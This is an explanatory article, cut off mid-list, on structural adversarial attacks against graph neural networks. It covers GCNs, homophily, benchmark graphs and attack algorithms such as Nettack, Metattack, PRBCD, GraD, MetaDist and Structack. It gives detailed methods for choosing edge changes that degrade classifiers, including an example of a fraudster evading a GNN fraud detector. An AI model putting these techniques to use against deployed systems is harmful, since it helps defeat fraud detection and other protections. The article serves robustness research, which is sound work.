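# Structural adversarial attacks on graph neural networks and the mutual-information account of why they succeed

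## What is a structural attack on a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). It classifies a node by combining its attributes with those of its neighbours, usually more than once, so that information travels along the edges. GNNs are used to recommend products, predict the properties of molecules, forecast traffic and flag fraud. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys these and many other uses.

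A structural attack exploits a GNN's reliance on neighbours. The attacker adds or removes a small share of the edges, without changing any node's attributes, to make the GNN misclassify nodes.

### Node classification on a citation network

The usual test case is a citation network. In Cora, a collection of 2,708 research papers, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. Each paper has a 1,433-entry vector recording which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. Each paper also has one of seven topics, and the task is to predict the topic.

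The task is hard because few papers are labelled. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, which is 140 papers for Cora, or about 5% of the total. They gave the model every paper's word vector and all the citations, but only those 140 topic labels, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 other papers. Citations help because papers mostly cite work in their own area, so a paper whose words are ambiguous may still be linked to papers whose words clearly indicate the topic.

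Three matrices represent the graph data. The attribute matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per attribute. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and a 0 otherwise. The matrix $Y$ holds the labels. A structural attack replaces $A$ with an altered matrix $A'$ and leaves $X$ and $Y$ unchanged.

### The graph convolutional network

Most of the work on structural attacks uses the model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer of it computes

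$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I.$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds one vector per node at layer $l$, starting from the raw attributes, $H^{(0)} = X$.

Multiplying by an adjacency matrix $A$ adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours. *Exploiting Contextual Information with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this sum leaves out the node itself. The GCN therefore adds the identity matrix $I$ to $A$, which gives every node a self-loop, an edge to itself.

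$\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$, including its self-loop. Multiplying by $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ on both sides divides the adjacency entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$. Without this normalisation, a paper with a hundred citations would get far larger values than a paper with two. The normalised sum is close to an average over the node and its neighbours.

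The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ is the same for every node and is the only part of the model that training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The standard model stacks two such layers and ends with a softmax, which turns each node's final vector into probabilities over the classes. Training minimises the prediction error on the labelled nodes only.

Suppose a node has three neighbours, each of which also has three. With self-loops every count is 4, so the formula gives the node's own vector and each neighbour's vector a weight of 1/4. If an attacker adds an edge to an unrelated node that also had three neighbours, the unrelated node's vector enters with weight 1/5, the same as the first node's own vector, and makes up just under a fifth of the total weight. The example is not extreme, since the average paper in Cora has 3.9 links. Because the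 model has two layers, the new edge also affects predictions for nodes one step further away.

A classifier that uses only the node features $X$ is immune to structural attacks, because they don't change its input. It is therefore the natural baseline in this field. If a GNN under attack is less accurate than this baseline, ignoring the edges would have given better predictions.

### Homophily and the benchmark graphs

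Averaging over neighbours helps when neighbours tend to belong to the same class. The name for this tendency is homophily, and the simplest measure of it is edge homophily, which Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, define as the fraction of edges that connect nodes of the same class:

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges } \{u,v\} \text{ with } y_u = y_v}{\text{number of edges}}.$$

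A graph with a low $h$ is heterophilic. A cross-class edge connects nodes of different classes, and $1-h$ is the share of edges that are cross-class.

*Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) tested GCNs on synthetic versions of Cora with adjustable $h$. At $h = 0.7$ the GCN's averaging step raised accuracy to 84.5%, against 71.7% for a features-only classifier. At $h = 0.1$ the same step lowered accuracy to 37.1%, while the features-only classifier stayed at about 75%.

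Five real graphs recur in the experiments on structural attacks:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Attributes per node | Classes | Edge homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 | 0.81 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 3,703 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 31,371 | 2,325 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 198,423 | 2,089 | 5 | 0.22 |

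The first three are citation networks. Their sizes and homophily come from Platonov and colleagues, and *Beyond Fixed Features* (Maji, Gaur and Durai, 2026) gives matching figures for Cora and Pubmed. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of English Wikipedia articles. An edge is a link between two articles, an article's attributes record which nouns occur in its text, and its label is one of five bands of monthly traffic.

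Papers report different edge counts for the Wikipedia graphs. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives 31,371 undirected edges for Chameleon, while *Commute Graph Neural Networks* (2024), the source of the two low homophily values in the table, gives 36,101. *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives 62,792 because it counts each link twice, so the Squirrel figure above is half of its 396,846. The count matters because researchers state the number of edges an attacker may change as a percentage of the total. Five per cent of Chameleon is 1,569 edges by the first count and 3,140 by the last.

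Homophily values also vary a little. *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports edge homophily of 0.28 for Chameleon and 0.24 for Squirrel. All of these values are close to what chance would give, since with five classes of nearly equal size, about a fifth of randomly placed edges would join nodes of the same class. The edges in Chameleon and Squirrel are therefore placed almost independently of class, rather than with a strong preference for joining nodes of different classes.

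A worse defect is that more than half of the nodes in both graphs are duplicates, with exactly the same traffic figure and neighbours as another node (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023, *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*). Removing the duplicates leaves 890 nodes in Chameleon and 2,223 in Squirrel. Because copies of one article land in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by matching neighbourhoods. GraphSAGE, another common GNN, classified 74.9% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly but only 46.2% of its other nodes. Removing the duplicates lowered a GCN's accuracy on Chameleon from 50.2% to 40.9%, but barely changed it on Squirrel.

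The original versions are still in use. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) reports its main results on them, and in a separate test on the filtered versions its GCN reaches 35.6% accuracy on Chameleon and 34.8% on Squirrel. Both versions are awkward for studying attacks, because a GCN has little accuracy to lose on the filtered graphs, and an attack on the originals may do part of its damage by disrupting the match between duplicates.

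### The attacker's problem

Attackers often change edges and leave attributes alone because edges are all they can reach. Ai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, give the example of a fraudulent user on a shopping site. The site represents users and products as nodes and their interactions as edges, and it runs a GNN to detect fraud. The fraudster cannot edit other users' basic information but can buy or rate the products that honest customers buy, and each purchase or rating creates an edge. Enough well-chosen purchases may place the fraudulent account in a neighbourhood that looks honest.

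Ai and colleagues write the general problem as an optimisation at two levels. Let $f_\theta$ be a GNN with weights $\theta$, and let $\delta$ be the change to the adjacency matrix, with +1 where the attacker adds an edge, −1 where the attacker removes one and 0 elsewhere. The attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(X, A+\delta),\, Y\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X, A+\delta),\, Y\big),$$

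with a budget $B$ on the number of changed edges. The attacked structure is then $A' = A + \delta^*$.

In the second line of the formula, the victim, unaware of the attack, trains on the altered graph by choosing the weights that minimise the usual loss $\mathcal{L}$. In the first line, the attacker anticipates this training and picks the change to the graph that makes the trained model perform worst. The attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is small when the attack succeeds, and a simple choice for it is the negative of the classification loss.

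Researchers limit the attacker to a budget of edge changes because an attacker free to rewire the whole graph could make it useless, and the owner would presumably notice. They usually express the budget as a perturbation rate, the number of changed edges as a share of the edges in the clean graph. On Cora, a rate of 5% allows 264 changes, and a rate of 20%, the highest that Ai and colleagues use in their main comparisons, allows about 1,056.

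Finding an exact solution is infeasible even at these sizes. Cora has about 3.67 million pairs of nodes that the attacker could link or unlink, and the number of ways to choose 264 of them has more than 1,200 digits. Evaluating each choice properly would require training a GNN from scratch. Practical attacks such as Mettack therefore approximate the solution, mostly by following gradients.

### Timing, targets and knowledge

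The two-level problem describes a poisoning attack, in which the attacker changes the graph before the victim trains on it. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes edges after the victim has trained on the clean graph but before the model makes its predictions. The weights then come from $A$ instead of $A + \delta$ and no longer depend on the attacker's choice, so the inner problem drops out. Poisoning can distort both the weights that the model learns and the neighbourhoods that it averages over when it predicts, while evasion can distort only the neighbourhoods. *SFR-GNN* (Ai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats poisoning as the natural setting for semi-supervised node classification, where the model trains and predicts on the same graph.

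Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack, such as the fraudster's, is meant to make the model misclassify one chosen node, and its loss is computed on that node alone. A global attack is meant to lower accuracy across all nodes, and a competitor might use one to make a whole system useless. Results for the two kinds are not directly comparable, because a few edges around one node can be a large change for that node but a negligible one for the whole graph.

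Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With full knowledge (the white-box setting), the attacker has the graph, the attributes, the labels and the victim's model. With partial knowledge, the attacker may have the graph and some labels but not the model, and trains a surrogate model, hoping that edge changes that fool the surrogate will also fool the victim. An attacker who knows still less may only be able to submit changes and observe the predictions. When the victim uses a defence, it matters a great deal whether the attacker knew of it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes the changes against the defended model itself.

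Ai and colleagues assume an attacker who has complete knowledge of the victim, can see the clean graph and can change any edge within the budget. The defender sees only the altered graph and doesn't know how it was altered. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. A fraudster on the shopping site controls the edges of only a few accounts and cannot delete a purchase that two strangers have made, so damage figures obtained under these assumptions probably overstate what one such user could do. The figures are still not a true worst case, because the attacks only approximate the best choice of edges and a better search could do more harm within the same budget.

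### Measuring what attributes and structure tell about a label

One explanation of why these attacks work rests on information theory, and it needs only a few definitions. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A label that is equally likely to be either of two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. A label that never varies has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

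$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

Suppose a label is a fair coin flip between two classes, and an attribute agrees with it 90% of the time. Seeing the attribute reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, so their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A classifier that copied the attribute would be right 90% of the time, even though the attribute supplies only a little over half of the information needed to be right every time.

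Conditional mutual information asks what a second source adds to the first:

$$I(A;Y|X) = H(Y|X) - H(Y|X,A).$$

This is the information the structure adds about the labels once the attributes are known. In the same example, suppose the structure provides one more clue, such as the class of a neighbour, which agrees with the label 80% of the time and errs independently of the attribute. On its own, this clue gives 0.28 bits of information about the label. Once the attribute is known, it adds only about 0.10 bits, because the attribute already provides much of the same information.

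Conditioning can also increase mutual information. If a label records whether two fair coin flips match, either flip alone gives no information about it, but once one flip is known, the other gives one bit. The information that a graph's structure gives about the labels therefore depends on the attributes that come with it.

Two rules connect these quantities. The chain rule states that the information in two sources together is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds:

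$$I((X,A);Y) = I(X;Y) + I(A;Y|X).$$

In the example, the two terms are 0.53 and 0.10 bits, which total roughly 0.64 bits when added before rounding. The mutual-information account of structural attacks starts from this split between attributes and structure.

The data processing inequality states that no computation can add information about the label that was missing from its input:

$$I(f(X,A);Y) \le I((X,A);Y).$$

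Here $f$ can be any function chosen without access to the labels it must predict, including a trained GNN. Equality holds only if the output of $f$ preserves all the information about $Y$ in the input. The inequality gives an upper bound but no lower bound, so a poor classifier can extract very little from an information-rich input.

These quantities are averages over a probability distribution, but Cora is a single graph, so computing them requires choosing what to treat as random. Platonov and colleagues (2022) make the simple choice of drawing an edge at random. They then measure the fraction by which knowing the label at one end reduces the entropy of the label at the other. They call this fraction label informativeness, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0.59 for Cora, 0.45 for Citeseer and 0.41 for Pubmed.

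Label informativeness can be high in a heterophilic graph. If nodes of class 1 link only to class 2, and nodes of class 3 only to class 4, then $h$ is zero, but a neighbour's class still determines the node's own. In synthetic graphs that varied both properties, the accuracy of GraphSAGE had a rank correlation of 0.93 with label informativeness and only 0.05 with a version of homophily corrected for chance. But label informativeness ignores the attributes, so it cannot substitute for $I(A;Y|X)$. A citation graph may score 0.59 even if its edges add little information about the labels beyond what the words of the papers provide.

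## How do attackers choose which edges to change?

Even a small graph has too many possible attacks to check them all, and searching for one edge at a time is also too slow. Suppose that, to choose each edge, an attacker tried flipping every pair of nodes in Cora (adding the edge if it is missing, removing it if it is there), retrained the GCN after each trial, and kept the most harmful flip. If training took one second, choosing the first edge would take 42 days, and choosing all 264 edges of a 5% budget would take about 31 years.

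Attackers therefore need a quick way to estimate the harm each flip would do. In machine learning, such estimates usually come from gradients, which measure how much a loss would change if an input changed slightly. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) describes two obstacles to using gradients here. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change it slightly, and in a poisoning attack the harm appears only after the victim has retrained. The main algorithms differ mostly in how they get around these obstacles.

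### Nettack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, designed Nettack to make a GNN misclassify one chosen node, $v_0$. Nettack avoids gradients over edges by using a surrogate so simple that the attacker can calculate the exact effect of each flip on it. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between its layers, which leaves

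$$Z' = \text{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

The attacker trains this model once on the clean graph and then freezes $W$. The product $C = XW$ gives each node a fixed score for each class, based only on its own attributes. The edges, through $\hat A^2$, determine how much each node's scores count towards the target's prediction. The attacker tries to maximise the margin by which the best wrong class beats the original one:

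$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \big[\hat A^2 C\big]_{v_0 c} - \big[\hat A^2 C\big]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}}.$$

Nettack searches greedily. It calculates the margin that each permitted flip would produce, makes the best flip, and repeats until it reaches its budget. The search is fast because only nodes within two steps of the target affect its prediction, and because Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of $\hat A^2$ in constant time after a flip.

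The number of edges an attacker needs to add depends on which ones they choose. Take the node from the previous section with three neighbours, each of which also has three, and consider a single layer of averaging. Suppose the node and its neighbours each have a score of +1 in favour of the correct class, so that the average is +1. If the attacker links the node to unrelated nodes that also had three neighbours and have scores of −1, the average turns negative only at the fifth new edge. If the attacker instead chooses nodes that score −2 and had only one neighbour, two edges are enough. Fewer edges are needed because the scores are stronger and because the GCN's normalisation gives more weight to neighbours with a low degree (few edges).

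The attacker may not control the target's own edges. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish a direct attack, which changes edges at the target, from an influencer attack, which changes edges only at other nodes and affects the target through the second layer. They also require the altered graph to look natural. Degrees in real networks often roughly follow a power law, so they fit one power law to the degrees before the attack, another to those after it, and a third to both sets together. They permit an edge change only if the two separate fits are barely better than the shared one.

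Nettack optimises its changes against a model with fixed weights, so its search does not account for the victim model being retrained afterwards. Even so, it still produced the highest misclassification rates in many of the settings tested in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack (also written Mettack) to lower accuracy across the whole graph, taking retraining into account. The attack treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure, like a learning rate, and computes how changing the matrix would affect the final loss.

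The surrogate is again the linearised two-layer GCN. Its weights start at random values $\theta_0$ and move by gradient descent with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A,X)\big).$$

Every step uses $A$, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on $A$ as well. The derivative of the loss that the attacker wants to raise therefore has two parts:

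$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

The meta-gradient combines two effects of an edge. The first is its effect on the predictions when the weights stay fixed. The second is its effect on the weights themselves, which the attacker obtains by applying the chain rule backwards through all the training steps (100 in the paper's experiments).

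A normal gradient step would turn the graph into a dense matrix of fractional edges. Metattack uses the meta-gradient only to rank flips, and each round goes as follows:

1. Train the surrogate from scratch on the current graph.
2. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse its sign for pairs that already share an edge, since the only possible change there is a removal.
4. Flip the pair with the highest score, provided that the flip leaves no node isolated and keeps the degree distribution close to the original.

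The attacker also needs a loss that reflects errors on the unlabelled nodes, whose labels are hidden. The attacker can raise the loss on the labelled nodes and hope that errors on the unlabelled nodes increase too. In most tests, it worked better to train the surrogate on the clean graph, record its predictions for the unlabelled nodes, and treat these pseudo-labels as the true labels for the rest of the attack. On Cora-ML, a variant of Cora with 2,810 papers, changing 5% of the edges raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 22.0% with the labelled nodes alone and to 24.5% with pseudo-labels. Giving the attacker the true labels raised it only to 21.0% in that test, but gave a slightly better average rank across all the models and graphs.

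Tracing the gradient through training is computationally demanding but proved necessary. A version that trained the surrogate but ignored how the weights depend on the graph reached an error rate of only 17.2%, barely above that of the clean graph. Zügner and Günnemann also attacked Cora-ML with a 25% budget, and most of the harm came through training. A GCN with weights learned on the clean graph was 85% accurate on the clean graph and 83% accurate on the attacked one. With weights learned on the attacked graph, accuracy was only about 50%, even when the model made its predictions on the clean graph.

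About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were additions. Additions between different classes made up 71.4% of all changes, and removals within a class made up 15.3%. DICE, a simple baseline, also adds edges between classes and removes edges within them, but picks them at random using the true labels of every node. With the same 5% budget, DICE raised the GCN's error rate only to 18.0%, so Metattack must be choosing particularly harmful edges among the many that cross class boundaries.

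The method commits to one edge flip at a time, so it may miss sets of edges that do more harm together than their individual scores suggest. It also stores a score for every pair of nodes, which limits it to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics processor.

### Projected gradient descent

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid the one-at-a-time search by allowing fractional edges during the search. They give every pair of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which represents how strongly the attacker favours flipping that pair. Because edges can be fractional, the loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, and the attacker can adjust them all at once.

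After each gradient step the numbers may exceed the budget $\epsilon$ or fall outside the permitted range. The algorithm then projects them back to the nearest permitted values, which means subtracting the same amount $\mu$ from each number and clipping the results to between 0 and 1:

$$s_i \leftarrow \min\big(1, \max(0,\; a_i - \mu)\big), \qquad \text{with } \mu \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i s_i = \epsilon.$$

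If a step produces the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and the budget is one edge, then $\mu = 0.4$ and the values become 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If the sum is already within the budget, clipping is enough. Because the budget limits the total, raising the values of some pairs can lower those of others, and a pair with a high value early on can end up with a low one.

The attacker must finally either flip each pair of nodes or leave it unchanged, so Xu and colleagues treat each $s_i$ as the probability of flipping that pair. They draw 20 random sets of flips, discard those that exceed the budget and keep the most harmful of the rest.

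Xu and colleagues' basic attack assumes the model's weights are fixed, as in an evasion attack. With a 5% budget on Cora, it raised a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack on the same fixed model reached 25.2%. Metattack reached only 22.7%, but its edges had been optimised for a model that would be retrained. For that setting, Xu and colleagues built a min-max version, which alternates between updating the edges to raise the model's loss and updating the weights to lower it. Against a retrained model, it did slightly better than Metattack on Cora (30.8% error against 29.6%) and no better on Citeseer.

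It is less clear whether edges chosen against fixed weights remain harmful after retraining. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) trained a GCN on a version of Cora altered by the fixed-weight attack with cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy was 83.7%, slightly above the 82.8% for the clean graph. In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) also retrained on the altered graph, but found that projected gradient descent lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 75.2%, more than Metattack did. The two papers used different versions of Cora and different splits of the labelled nodes, and it is unclear from these results which difference was responsible.

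### PRBCD for large graphs

Projected gradient descent still keeps one number for every pair of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) estimates that such an attack on Pubmed, which has 194 million pairs, needs about 20 GB of memory. For a citation graph of 169,000 papers, just storing the full adjacency matrix would take 115 GB.

Their solution, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD), relies on the fact that almost all of these numbers will end up as zero. The algorithm works on a random block of pairs:

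1. Draw a block of $b$ pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, take a step and project onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs that still have a positive probability and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, drop the weakest so that half of the block is new.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the probabilities of those that remain.
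5. Draw whole edges from the final probabilities, as in the original method.

PRBCD's memory use grows with the block size instead of the square of the number of nodes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) applied PRBCD to the 169,000-paper graph with blocks of one million node pairs. The graph has about 14 billion pairs, so 200 rounds could cover at most about 1.4% of them.

Examining only a small part of the search space seems to weaken the attack surprisingly little, presumably because many different edges would do similar harm. Geisler and colleagues compared the two methods on Cora-ML, where both fit in memory, with a 10% budget. A GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 64.5% under PRBCD and to 66.2% under the full method. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, but running more rounds partly made up for a small block. Training a model on the 169,000-paper graph and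 attacking it together took less than two minutes.

PRBCD in this form attacks a model whose weights are fixed. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adapted it to poisoning by combining its random blocks with gradients computed through the training process, as in Metattack.

### Where the loss sends the budget

All of these global attacks sum a loss over many nodes, and the choice of loss determines which nodes the attack uses its budget on. The attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Attacks therefore usually use cross-entropy instead, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives the correct class (or the pseudo-label, when the attacker doesn't know the correct class).

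Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker can keep raising it by making the model more confident in mistakes it already makes, which doesn't lower accuracy. On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw the loss rise during an attack without a fall in accuracy. On Pubmed, an attack that maximized cross-entropy used much of its 1% budget on nodes that the model already misclassified.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, illustrate how an attack can waste its budget. Suppose removing an edge between two nodes lowers the model's confidence in the correct class from 0.7 to 0.2 for one node and from 0.7 to 0.6 for the other. The attacker should next target the node at 0.6, since the model already misclassifies the other. But the node at 0.2 now produces the larger gradient, so the attack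 is likely to keep targeting it, which lowers the model's confidence and enlarges the gradient further.

The size of this bias follows from the softmax. Let $z$ be a node's logits, the class scores that go into the softmax. The derivatives of $q$ with respect to the logits have absolute values that sum to $2q(1-q)$. The derivative of $-\log q$ with respect to $q$ has size $1/q$. By the chain rule, the total pull of a node under cross-entropy is

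$$\|\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\|_1 = \frac{1}{q}\cdot 2q(1-q) = 2(1-q).$$

The factor $1/q$ causes the trouble. Liu and colleagues remove it in their attack, GraD (short for gradient debias), by using the probability $q$ itself as the quantity to push down. The pull is then

$$\|\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{GraD}}\|_1 = 2q(1-q),$$

which is largest at $q = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends.

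| Probability of the correct class, $q$ | Pull under cross-entropy, $2(1-q)$ | Pull under GraD's loss, $2q(1-q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (already misclassified) | 1.90 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 (confidently correct) | 0.10 | 0.095 |

Cross-entropy gives a node that is already misclassified almost twice as much weight as one near the decision boundary. GraD's loss gives the node near the boundary more than five times as much weight as either a misclassified node or one that the model confidently classifies correctly. This weight is one of two factors in an edge's score. The other is how strongly the edge affects the node's logits, which depends on the graph and the model.

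GraD otherwise uses the same linear surrogate and pseudo-labels as Metattack, and also flips one edge per round. With a 5% budget, the change of loss lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 71.4%, compared with 75.8% for Metattack, and on Citeseer to 55.8%, compared with 60.4%. The advantage was less consistent against other kinds of GNN. On Citeseer, it shrank to 0.2 points against a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On Polblogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes, GraD did slightly worse than Metattack against GraphSAGE.

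Ignoring misclassified nodes helps some attacks much more than others. Geisler and colleagues tried a masked cross-entropy that counts only the nodes the model still classifies correctly. It roughly doubled the fall in accuracy in a greedy attack on Pubmed, but hardly helped in projected gradient descent. They attribute this to nodes dropping out of the loss as soon as they are misclassified, after which keeping the edge flips that caused the error no longer increases the loss. The projection then reduces the weights of those flips to make room for others, and the model classifies the node correctly again. They therefore prefer a loss based on the hyperbolic tangent of the margin between the best wrong class and the correct one, which favours nodes near the decision boundary but keeps pushing them a little after they cross it.

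### MetaDist

Peng and Xu see two further weaknesses in Metattack and GraD. Both attacks treat pseudo-labels the same whether the surrogate assigned them with 51% or 99% confidence. They also take the pseudo-labels from the clean graph and don't update them as the attack changes edges.

Their attack, MetaDist, uses two surrogates. A teacher, initially trained on the clean graph, gives each unlabelled node a soft label, which is a full distribution $P$ over the classes. A student trains on the altered graph in each round and produces its own distribution $Q$. The attacker looks for the flip that most increases the disagreement between them, which MetaDist measures with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

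$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The ordinary KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, weights each class by the teacher's probability. It shares cross-entropy's fault of growing without limit as the student's probability for the teacher's most likely class approaches zero. The reverse version, $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$, weights each class by the student's probability, which dampens the gradient from classes to which the student assigns almost no probability.

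With only two classes, the pull of a node under reverse KL simplifies to

$$\|\nabla_z D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\|_1 = 2q(1-q)\,\left|\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|,$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the correct class. This is GraD's pull multiplied by the gap between the two models' log-odds. If the teacher is 95% sure of the correct class, the pull is 0.56 at $q = 0.05$, 1.47 at $q = 0.5$ and zero at $q = 0.95$, where the models agree. Ordinary KL would give 1.8, 0.9 and zero.

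Reverse KL thus concentrates on undecided nodes but gives misclassified ones more relative weight than GraD's loss does. Its pull at $q = 0.05$ is 38% of its pull at $q = 0.5$, compared with 19% for GraD's loss. This fits Peng and Xu's analysis of the victims' mistakes, in which the model's confidence in its wrong answers was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 after GraD and mostly close to 1 after MetaDist. Pushing misclassified nodes somewhat further is probably worthwhile, because a node that has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the victim's.

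Peng and Xu also say that reverse KL produces larger gradients, more than ten times the size of GraD's for undecided nodes. Size alone is a weak explanation, because the attack flips the pair with the highest score, and multiplying every score by ten would leave the same pair at the top. How the gradient varies from node to node can change which pair is chosen.

In each round, MetaDist updates the teacher with a single training step, using the student's final training gradient, and the teacher then produces new soft labels for the current graph. The update is limited to one step because full retraining on the altered graph would make the teacher a copy of the student, and the disagreement between them would vanish. The teacher still needs some updating, because with its original weights its predictions would become unreliable on a heavily altered graph.

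Peng and Xu compared the attacks with a 5% budget, training each victim from scratch ten times on the altered graph. The table gives the mean accuracy of a GCN, in per cent:

| Graph | No attack | Metattack | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 | 68.3 | 60.5 | 57.6 |
| Polblogs | 95.2 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| Cora-ML | 85.6 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 73.8 |

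MetaDist reduced accuracy the most on all four graphs, and also when the victim was a GAT. The GAT was more robust, though, keeping 78.6% accuracy on Cora under MetaDist and 79.7% under GraD. Much of the newer attacks' advantage therefore depended on the victim resembling the surrogate.

When Peng and Xu removed parts of MetaDist, the loss mattered most. Replacing reverse KL with ordinary KL raised the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 67.2% to 75.0%, about the same as under Metattack. Replacing the adapting teacher with a fixed one raised it only to 68.4%, still below the 69.5% under GraD. On Citeseer, however, the GCN's accuracy with the fixed teacher was 61.5%, a point higher than under GraD, so MetaDist needed both parts to beat GraD there.

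### Attacks that use less information

Every method so far needs a differentiable model and the node attributes. An attacker who can only submit altered graphs and observe the predictions has no gradients to follow. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) handles this case with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The program adds or removes edges one by one and receives a reward only at the end, +1 if the classifier gets the target wrong and −1 otherwise. It chooses each edge one endpoint at a time, so it compares about $2N$ options instead of $N^2$ on a graph with $N$ nodes. Once trained, it can attack new targets without querying the classifier again.

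Other attacks select nodes by their position in the graph. GOttack, published in 2025, groups nodes by their orbits, the distinct places a node can occupy in a small connected subgraph, such as the middle or the end of a three-node path. It uses these groups to narrow down which nodes it links to its target.

Structack, by Hussain and colleagues, uses the least information of these attacks. It chooses edges using only the clean adjacency matrix $A$, without attributes, labels or a surrogate model. Its choices therefore don't depend on the attributes $X$, whereas in Nettack, Metattack and their successors, $X$ enters the surrogate's predictions and so influences which edges the attacker picks.

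An attacker who lacks this information can use two observations instead. First, the GCN's normalisation scales the influence of a neighbour $w$ on a node $u$ by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_w}$, where $d_u$ and $d_w$ are their degrees, so a new edge has the most effect between two low-degree nodes. Second, nodes that are far apart in the graph usually belong to different communities, and so often to different classes. Hussain and colleagues tested both ideas by adding random edges to five graphs, and the edges did more harm when they joined low-degree or distant nodes.

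To add $k$ edges, Structack proceeds as follows:

1. Rank all nodes by centrality, a measure of how prominent a node is in the network. The simplest choice is the degree.
2. Take the $2k$ least central nodes and split them into two halves.
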